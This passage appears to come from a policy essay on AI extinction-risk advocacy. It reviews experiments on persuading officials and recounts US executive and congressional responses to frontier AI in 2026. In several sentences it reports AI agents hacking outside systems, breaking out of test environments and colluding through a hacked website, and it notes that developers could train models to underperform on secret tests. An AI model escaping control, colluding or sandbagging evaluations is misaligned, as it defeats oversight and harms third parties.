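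Whether the city already sent a similar letter did matter. Cities kept using the letter 67 percent of the time (14 of 21) when the trial had revised an existing one, but 12 percent of the time (6 of 52) when the trial had introduced a new one. An existing letter goes out next year anyway, while somebody has to restart a new one. Much the same may be true of laws, since the three American chip bills advanced as part of the annual defence bill. The comparison is loose, because an amendment can still fail, as Alex Sobel's did.

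### Constituents' calls and donors' meetings

Officials also listen to people who can vote for them or pay for their campaigns. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) describes a trial Bergan ran with Rick Cole on a Michigan bill requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. In 2011 a consulting firm phoned voters, read them a short description of the bill and offered to connect them immediately to their legislator's office. The trial randomly assigned each legislator either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. Legislators assigned calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned none.

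Sixty-five calls worked no better than 22. State legislators seldom hear from voters about an obscure bill, so a few calls may be enough to make it seem important. An earlier trial by Bergan, which the Effective Altruism Forum post *Writing Your Representatives* also reviews, found an even larger effect of about 20 points. Bergan expects calls to have less influence on prominent, polarised issues. AI is becoming such an issue, so a small calling campaign would probably have done more in 2023 than now. Such a campaign would still suit a low-profile measure, such as whistleblower protection, better than a ban on superintelligence. Emails from ControlAI's British supporters won few signatures, but they asked parliamentarians to sign a statement about extinction rather than vote for a popular bill.

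*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2015) reports an experiment on whether donors get more access to congressional officials. It was run with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted members of Congress to cosponsor a ban on a chemical. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action emailed 191 congressional offices, all of one party, asking each to meet about a dozen of the group's local members. All of these local members had given money to some political campaign. The emails to a random third of the offices called them "local campaign donors", and the rest called them "local constituents".

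The label made little difference to whether the office agreed to a meeting (48 percent against 43 percent), but it strongly affected who came. The member of Congress or the chief of staff met the group in 12.5 percent of the offices that knew about the donations (8 of 64) and in 2.4 percent of the others (3 of 127). With so few of these meetings, the exact ratio is uncertain, but chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a hundred times.

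The emails did not mention any donations to that particular member. Large donors who know a legislator personally probably get more access. Kalla and Broockman could not tell whether better meetings led to more support, because only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion of each group. The finding that donors get better meetings does not depend on the bill being about a chemical, so it probably applies to AI. Campaigners on extinction risk could mention their own donors, but the companies and investors behind the AI super PACs can use the same advantage on a much larger scale.

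### What news coverage changes

Newspapers choose their stories partly by what readers already care about, so it is hard to tell whether coverage creates public interest or follows it. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) persuaded editors to let them randomize when stories ran. They recruited 48 mostly small American outlets over several years, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. In each experiment, two to five outlets prepared articles on a shared subject within a broad area such as immigration, climate or jobs. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar and randomly chose one for publishing the articles.

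They did this 35 times. In a week with the articles, Americans wrote about 13,000 more Twitter posts on the policy area, an increase of 10.4 percent. The better-known figure of 62.7 percent compares the week's extra posts with one average day. Discussion rose among both Democrats and Republicans, and returned to normal by about the sixth day. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 points towards the view in the articles, although this could be because people who already agreed had started to speak up.

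That is a big effect for about three small outlets. But the researchers mostly chose quiet weeks, and a few articles about AI in late 2026 would compete with a lot of other AI coverage. The researchers also did not measure whether any official noticed.

A later paper, *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025), reports four experiments run with Focus Online, a very large German news site, with more than 15,000 participants in total. The experiments compared the effects of true and false stories about crime, the economy, the environment and gender equality. The stories had a large effect on readers' knowledge of the facts and almost none on their political attitudes or the policies they favoured, at least in the short term. Sponsored articles, which almost anyone can buy, affected readers' knowledge nearly as much as the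 site's own journalism, so an AI company could buy much of the influence that a news site's reporting has.

Opinion articles, which argue for a conclusion, seem to do more to change people's views. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby found in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* that reading one moved both ordinary readers and elites by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the change lasted at least a month. But their volunteers read the articles as part of a study, whereas most newspaper readers can skip an opinion piece they expect to dislike. A reporter who reveals that a company has cut its safety tests may inform readers without increasing their support for a law, unless someone else argues for one.

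### Which warnings make people act

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk to the public about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should mostly talk about jobs and children instead. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

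The researchers give three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with dangers that resemble something in their own lives. A parent can more easily imagine a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide than a takeover by superintelligence.

This method forces people to rank messages, so one theme has to come last even if all six would have persuaded them. It also measures what people find compelling rather than what they go on to do. In the team's focus groups, people who were worried about their jobs rarely saw politics as the answer and often felt that retraining was their own responsibility. The researchers work for campaign and policy groups. They accept that AI could cause extinction and object only to the tactic.

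The Social Change Lab, a British research group, came closer to measuring action. In a randomised trial published in March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. The researchers then measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental damage scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. The index compares harms with one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that only 14 percent of people were willing to act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

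The two studies had similar findings on extinction but differed on what works best. Jobs came first in the American study but were well behind in the British one, which included environmental damage as a topic.

Arguments about extinction do change what people think, however. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about harms that AI already causes. This is good evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts readers from present problems.

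So extinction messages seem to raise concern without producing much action. One possible reason is that people don't know what to do, whereas someone who objects to a data centre can go to the next planning meeting. In February 2026 about 300 people joined a London march by PauseAI, an international campaign group, its largest protest so far. At around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project fell through soon afterwards. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the petition also had an obvious target and concerned a decision that residents could still affect. If that is the main difference, campaigners need a more specific request at least as much as they need a more familiar danger.

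### Agreement and priority in the polls

Large majorities tell pollsters that they want AI regulation. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In a British survey, 89 percent of people wanted an independent regulator with enforcement powers, and only 15 percent thought there was already enough regulation.

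Results differ when polls ask people to choose among problems. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, two of whose staff co-wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Trippenbach and colleagues report that AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In the same survey, 60 percent worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Many people seem to see AI as part of problems they already have rather than as a separate issue.

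A legislator has good reason to pay more attention to how much voters prioritise an issue than to how many agree with a policy. In a district of 100,000 voters, 80,000 might favour AI safety rules but only 500 might change their vote over them. If 3,000 would change their vote over electricity bills, a sensible candidate would talk about those instead. Data centres have made this example fairly realistic. In May 2026 Gallup found that about seven in ten Americans opposed having one built near them.

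Polls may also fail to persuade officials because officials may not look at them. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) used a field experiment to test whether state legislators wanted to know their constituents' opinions, and concluded that most did not care. A poll is probably more useful to a legislator who already supports a bill and needs to show colleagues that supporting it is safe.

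All these surveys took place before the warnings from AI company employees in September 2026, which may have made AI a higher priority.

### The case for saying "extinction"

Soares rejects the advice to lead with other harms, partly because he thinks it is dishonest in a way that listeners will notice. Someone who privately fears extinction but argues about deepfakes will tend to make slightly odd arguments, because they consider deepfakes a secondary problem. Listeners may conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something, and stop trusting them. The state legislature experiments give this some indirect support. If legislators already discount advocates who have an interest in the outcome, an advocate with a concealed motive risks losing even more credibility.

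A more important objection is that different problems call for different laws. Neither a ban on AI companions for children nor a law against deepfakes would stop a company from training a superintelligence. Limits on data centres come closer because training needs data centres, but a state that refuses one to protect its water supply has no reason to object when the company builds it elsewhere. A milder message can win support for milder laws, but Soares thinks those laws would leave everyone just as likely to die. Soares reports watching people in policy circles promote worries such as bioterrorism for years without achieving anything that would prevent superintelligence.

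People who prefer to campaign on concrete harms reply that a law prompted by one harm can come to cover others. Britain's Online Safety Act owes much to the campaign that followed the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of self-harm material online. The Act covered much more than self-harm, and ministers have since extended it to AI chatbots. Allies with other concerns can also help protect laws on frontier models, as they did when the US Senate refused to block state AI laws.

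But the Act passed in 2023, six years after Molly Russell died. That is a normal time for a major law, but many forecasters now expect superintelligence in less time than that. Soares argues that there may be no time to lead people from familiar problems to the unfamiliar one. Starting with chatbots and building from there is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence in 2045, but not for someone who expects it in 2028.

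The message experiments do not settle this dispute, because they measured how many people would act, not which policies they would support. A campaign about electricity bills might recruit ten times as many people as one about extinction and still produce fewer supporters of a limit on AI training. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to randomly assign people different messages, then ask them all whether they support the same strict law.

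The best message may also depend on the audience. Members of the public have many other worries and little power over AI companies. Legislators and security officials deal with unlikely disasters in their work and can do something about them. This may be why the word "extinction" does badly in tests on the public but did not stop more than 100 British parliamentarians from signing a statement that used it. A group could reasonably use the word in private briefings and lead with other harms in its advertisements, as long as it is open about holding both concerns.

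### From tax letters to extinction risk

There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers briefed a random set of officials on extinction risk and measured what they did. The closest is probably one published in 2023 by the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy and recorded who engaged with the material. Legislators engaged about as much with emails that told a story as with emails that gave expert information. But the emails dealt with ethics and economic competition rather than extinction risk, and opening a link is a very small step towards acting on an issue.

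The Brazilian result should apply best to inexpensive measures that one official can adopt. For example, an agency could add a question about loss of control to an incident form it already uses, or refuse to buy AI systems from companies that do not publish safety tests. The result provides little evidence about a treaty or a cap on training, which would cost powerful companies a lot and need the agreement of many people who did not attend the briefing.

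Zelizer's first trial gives more reason to expect that briefings will lead sympathetic legislators to show their support publicly, as ControlAI's seem to have done. But a majority also has to include legislators who start out unsympathetic, and the briefings in the trial didn't persuade them. If the difference between the staffer and the advocate is real, it favours placing knowledgeable people inside legislatures over sending more campaigners to visit. Congressional fellows resemble the caucus staffer in some ways, though legislators might trust them less because their funding comes from outside.

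None of these experiments tested persuasion against an opponent with billions of dollars at stake. Business groups disliked one of the veterans' bills, which encouraged employers to give veterans a day off, but no industry was fighting to protect its main product. Persuasion would probably have a smaller effect on a law that would stop a company from building its next AI model, and might have none.

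Campaigners could measure this themselves with little extra work. A group that plans to write to every member of a legislature could contact them in random order. Suppose it writes to half of 650 members in the first six months and to the rest afterwards. If 8 percent of the first half and 2 percent of the second half have publicly supported its statement by the end of those six months, the gap is about three and a half times its standard error, far too large to attribute to chance. Members not yet contacted might copy colleagues who have been, as Zelizer's legislators did, so the comparison would, if anything, understate the effect.

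## The White House in 2026: from voluntary model reviews to the Super Intelligence Force

The briefings in the state legislature experiments mostly moved officials who were already sympathetic. In 2025 the Trump administration had little sympathy for rules on AI developers and was removing them. Yet between early April and mid-June 2026 it set up a pre-release review of frontier models and forced Anthropic to take two models off the market. It acted mainly because one model could find and exploit software flaws, and concern about extinction risk played little part.

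### The position in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and in July 2025 the White House published an action plan that aimed to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott. In December, a few days before signing his order against state AI laws, Trump wrote that AI would be "DESTROYED IN ITS INFANCY" if 50 states had a say in the rules and the "APPROVAL PROCESS", StateScoop reported.

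Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) says the Trump administration systematically dismantled the Biden administration's AI safety work in that first year. CAISI survived, but Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* pointed out that the government had no legal authority to require reviews of models before release.

### What Mythos could do

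In early April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected institutions. The company said it was too dangerous for public release, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Mythos had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't know about, in major operating systems and web browsers.

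An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get into a machine. Mythos could help with both, which greatly shortens the time hackers need, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Defenders still have to write a fix, test it and get everyone to install it. Anthropic's early-access programme, Project Glasswing, let some defenders start before attackers had anything similar.

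Security officials could judge this danger with skills they already had. The National Security Agency (NSA) routinely looks for such flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful, but software makers could check whether each flaw it reported was real. Officials also already worried about the people who would misuse this model, so they didn't need a theory of what goals a future AI might have.

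### The order Trump cancelled, then signed

In May the White House was considering an order that might require companies to get a government "green light" before releasing advanced models, according to a Politico report that the Miami Herald summarized. The leading companies cooperated, partly to avoid "more draconian steps", as Axios put it. Google and Microsoft agreed that month to give the government access to their models for national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

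IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes three camps among Trump's advisers. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, put innovation first. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos in case foreign adversaries used them as weapons. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to show the government their new models voluntarily. None of these positions was about losing control of AI.

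Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with company executives in the Oval Office, but he cancelled the signing. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that, according to Politico's sources, Sacks had passed on the industry's concerns to Trump. Officials then considered changing the draft's 90-day review or dropping early access altogether, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

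WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes how senior aides eventually persuaded Trump that the administration could not put off a framework forever. He approved a new text on the evening of 1 June and signed it the next day without a ceremony. It cut the review from 90 days to 30 and changed little else. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling this the industry's "latest victory". Trump had attacked approval processes six months earlier, so signing the order was also a large concession. The aides who won it could see him whenever they needed to, which few campaigners or policy researchers can do.

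### How the review works

The order concerns only models with advanced hacking abilities. The law firms Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* set out its main steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, had 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability.
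2. The NSA's director decides which models count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" together, and these get the model next.

If a developer hands over its model on 1 September, the government can examine it until 1 October. A power company might then get access so it can repair its own systems, and the public would get the model after that. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as the time before public release.

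Every step is optional for the developer, and the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Biden's order, by contrast, required companies to report large training runs. Trump's order identifies models by what they can do instead of by training compute, so it still covers a model that hacks well even if efficiency gains let developers train it with less compute.

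But a model that had learned to deceive its developer and was only an average hacker would not. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded within days that the policy was about cybersecurity and national security rather than AI safety more broadly. The order also gave no role to CAISI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

Officials went through a draft of the framework with companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The test questions should be kept secret, since a developer could train its model to do badly on them. It is harder to see why outsiders shouldn't know what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous.

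### The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get an export licence before letting any foreign person use its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The rule applied even to foreigners living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone late that night (Fortune, 2026).

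The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that another American company had warned officials of a way around the models' safeguards that gave users access to the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and also found in other companies' models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

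OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a small group of customers, at the administration's request. Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information summarized in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). He added that this arrangement was not the company's "preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites sources who said Lutnick had phoned Altman to warn him not to release the model publicly without prior approval.

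CAISI then tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, nevertheless describe approval before release as the administration's current approach. That description fits the events of June much better than it fits the order. Only Anthropic received a legal command. OpenAI received a request, but it came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown, and the official who reportedly phoned Altman had also signed Anthropic's letter. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July, apparently without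 such pressure. A company with a strong new model therefore had good reason to seek approval that summer, although no rule required it.

The legal basis for the Anthropic letter was weak in places. Lutnick relied on the same 2018 export law as the chip controls. According to Mayer Brown, treating an AI model itself as a controlled technology is new, and so is treating online access to one as an export. The Commerce Department had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that online access was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let the department treat it as one. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

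### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can also put pressure on a company by refusing to buy from it. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI, without restrictions, but Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a supplier from defence work.

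The courts have disagreed about this. On 26 March a federal judge blocked the administration's government-wide ban on Anthropic, according to AI Law Wiki's *News March 26 2026* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes two later rulings. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that a supplier is a security risk if it can influence a model after the military has come to depend on it.

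The government could also use its buying power to promote safety, for instance by buying only from developers whose models had passed outside tests. In this case, it used that power against a company that wanted more limits on its product. The dispute also made the June letter look suspicious. Just Security notes that some observers wondered whether officials were singling Anthropic out, since other companies' models might have similar weaknesses.

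A president can use purchasing, security designations, export letters, testing agreements and phone calls without a new law, and together these give a good deal of control over which models reach the market. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress could even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was.

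Nearly all of these powers affect the sale or release of a model, and a system might escape control before its developer sells it. The June letter did affect work inside a company, because it covered Anthropic's foreign staff for two weeks. But that followed from how export law treats foreigners, and an American employee could have kept using the same model.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

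Trump's statements about AI varied a good deal that autumn. On 14 September he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he hosted the heads of the leading companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (owned by SpaceX) signed. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

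The accord contains four voluntary commitments, which Duball describes as a continuation of self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They include independent audits and protection against AI systems gaining unauthorized access (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Vice President Vance said the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

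On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it reports to Trump and Wiles and is meant to coordinate federal AI work so that America stays ahead.

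Reuters reported that in early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the US far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

These statements are more consistent than they appear. Trump cancelled the May order because of China, and his acceptance of guardrails in November also depended on China. His words were a poor guide to his officials' actions. They took their strictest known action, the June letter to Anthropic, three months before he called the danger a hoax.

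The force has no published power to fine a company or stop a release, but its leaders run agencies with other powers. For example, the Pentagon decides what it buys, and the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, perhaps including one that broke a public promise about safety. On 3 December the force and the six companies agreed on deadlines for the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

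| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up a safety-monitoring team of its own |
| End of 2026 | Sign up an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Publish a plan with dates for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring in basic internal standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members review compliance |

Six companies have promised to hire auditors though no law requires it, but the promise is much weaker than the yearly audits that the vetoed SB 1047 would have required. Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the companies had four weeks to find firms that could do the job, and that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Auditors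 also have a reason not to find too much wrong when the companies they audit choose and pay them.

### Speed and fragility

Executive action was much faster than legislation. About eight weeks passed between the Mythos preview and the signed order, and Lutnick's letter took effect within hours. California took 19 months to get from SB 1047's introduction to a signed law, and Congress had not passed the AI whistleblower bill more than two years after the reporting that prompted it. If a company discovered tomorrow that its new model was evading its controls, a letter from the Commerce Department would probably be the only legal tool that could be used in time.

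The same speed makes these measures easy to undo. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. Objections from one former adviser nearly stopped Trump's order, and the next president could revoke it on the first day. Agencies can also fail to carry out orders that stay in force. By April 2026 the Commerce Department had missed the deadline for its list of burdensome state AI laws, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Transformer reported in the spring that several officials were leaving the White House cyber office that had helped write the order, and that the administration had cut CISA's resources.

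Some of what the order created may be harder to remove. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) emphasizes the institutions the order set up, such as the NSA's classified tests. Agencies tend to keep programmes they have staffed, and companies get used to leaving time for a review. Another law firm, Skadden, writes in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that the framework could become the basis for stronger federal oversight. Stronger oversight would take an act of Congress.

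Secrecy also makes the arrangement more fragile. A company can challenge a published rule in court, a reporter can check whether officials follow it, and other companies can see that it applies to them too. The government published neither its letter to Anthropic nor the review framework. The public learned of Altman's memo because a reporter obtained it. If a future administration quietly stopped reviewing models, outsiders might not notice for months.

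### Did a demonstration persuade where arguments had not?

The timing strongly suggests that Mythos changed the administration's policy. Warnings about extinction had been public since 2023, and Vance had read *AI 2027* by May 2025, but the administration kept opposing regulation for another year. It began work on a review of models within about a month of the Mythos preview. This fits the experiment on Brazilian officials, who paid more for the results of larger studies, since thousands of verifiable software flaws are better evidence than an argument about what a future system might do.

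But because of Mythos, officials came to believe that people could misuse AI to attack computers, which is a separate claim from extinction risk. This case went through all six steps for hacking, because the June letter was enforcement. For loss of control, it is hard to argue that the president has got past the attention step. Officials who fear Chinese hackers may want companies to build the best hacking model faster, so that America has it first.

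The earlier arguments still had some effect, because they had helped build an institution the White House could use. CAISI employed people who could test a frontier model, and until September its head of safety was Paul Christiano, who had spent years working on the problem of losing control of AI. When officials wanted GPT-5.6 examined within days, they turned to CAISI, even though the order gave it no role. As with the chip bills of December 2026, officials could respond quickly to a sudden alarm because others had already done the preparation.

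Later incidents came closer to loss of control. After a July break-in at Hugging Face involving OpenAI's models, Anthropic confirmed three such incidents involving its own, according to Forlini. No foreign hacker was responsible for these break-ins. The September accord's commitment on unintended access covers this kind of behaviour, although its terms don't show whether the incidents led to it. Researchers could probably do more to persuade officials to take loss of control seriously with well-documented cases like these than with another estimate of the probability of extinction. But when a model breaks out of a test and is caught, a sceptical official could take that as evidence that companies will catch the next one.

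## A researcher's resignation in September 2026 and the response of Congress

AI agents broke into outside computer systems more than once in 2026, but for months Congress showed little urgency. Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* on 4 September that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German website in May and used it as a message board for one another. OpenAI officials had known for weeks and had not disclosed it. The Senate was in recess until 14 September.

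On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action. Congressional leaders did nothing before the November elections, but by early December Congress had three detailed proposals for regulating frontier models, two of them new since the resignation.

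### From a post on X to Congress

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). He left Anthropic after four months and gave up his equity, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI without enough caution. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* that he wanted the industry to coordinate and did not think companies should settle safety questions among themselves.

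Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with him on X under their own names. Marks wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years".

The story reached Congress the next day, when Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, called for a special session on AI. On Thursday, *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in the United Arab Emirates by The National, presented Coxon's message as the latest in a series of warnings from inside the industry. By then he had also been on CNN. Even the entertainment site Comic Sands covered him, in *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), with a screenshot from *Anderson Cooper 360*.

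By Friday, Democratic senator Mark Kelly had said that Washington "needs to wake up", and Republican senator Ted Cruz had gone on the daytime talk show *The View* and pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" (Reuters, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Most of the members calling for action were Democrats, but Solender also found a handful of Republicans. The members disagreed about what to do. Ted Lieu, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, promoted a bill requiring an off switch in AI systems. Bernie Sanders wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of Lieu's bill, said "we need AI to flourish" and asked for careful policymaking.

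Some legislators thought Coxon was mistaken. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said on 15 September that the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. President Trump had called the fear a hoax the day before. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Johnson as saying that AI companies "can self-police" and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium.

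### Why this warning travelled further

Daniel Kokotajlo, an insider at OpenAI, had risked money to speak out in 2024, as Coxon later did. Senators responded by asking about employment contracts and whistleblower protection, but his case did not lead dozens of legislators to demand limits on AI.

Coxon's colleagues agreed with him, which probably made a large difference. The current OpenAI employees who signed the open letter of June 2024 did so anonymously, but Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, used his own name. A politician could have dismissed Coxon as someone new to his job, but Hubinger was staying in his. Coxon's work may also have helped, because he worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, and was not paid to worry about safety.

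He also gave up four months of equity, a sacrifice the public could understand. The stake may have been small, but Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The recent break-ins gave people a reason to believe Coxon. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote on 13 September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he had been hearing about an "existential threat to humankind" for years, and he now pointed to researchers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" as early signs of it (Schiff, 2026). In November, three House members announced a safety bill in the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). None of them mentioned Coxon in it,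 but Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, spoke of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

Nobody can say how much each of these things contributed. OpenAI's leaders had issued their own warnings a few days before Coxon, an election was eight weeks away, and the mood in Washington had been changing since the spring. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, had described a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate after Anthropic revealed its hacking model Mythos in April (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Still, the combination of incidents and a public resignation seems to have mattered. Neither the 2024 warnings, which came without incidents, nor the incidents of early summer, which came without a public resignation, caused this much alarm in Congress.

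### Why leaders did nothing before the elections

When Solender's article appeared on 11 September, the House had only four days left in session before the elections, and Johnson planned to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centres. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

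The Senate had no agreed text either. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Five days later the Republican majority leader, John Thune, was still working on an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and wasn't sure it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch that day. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules.

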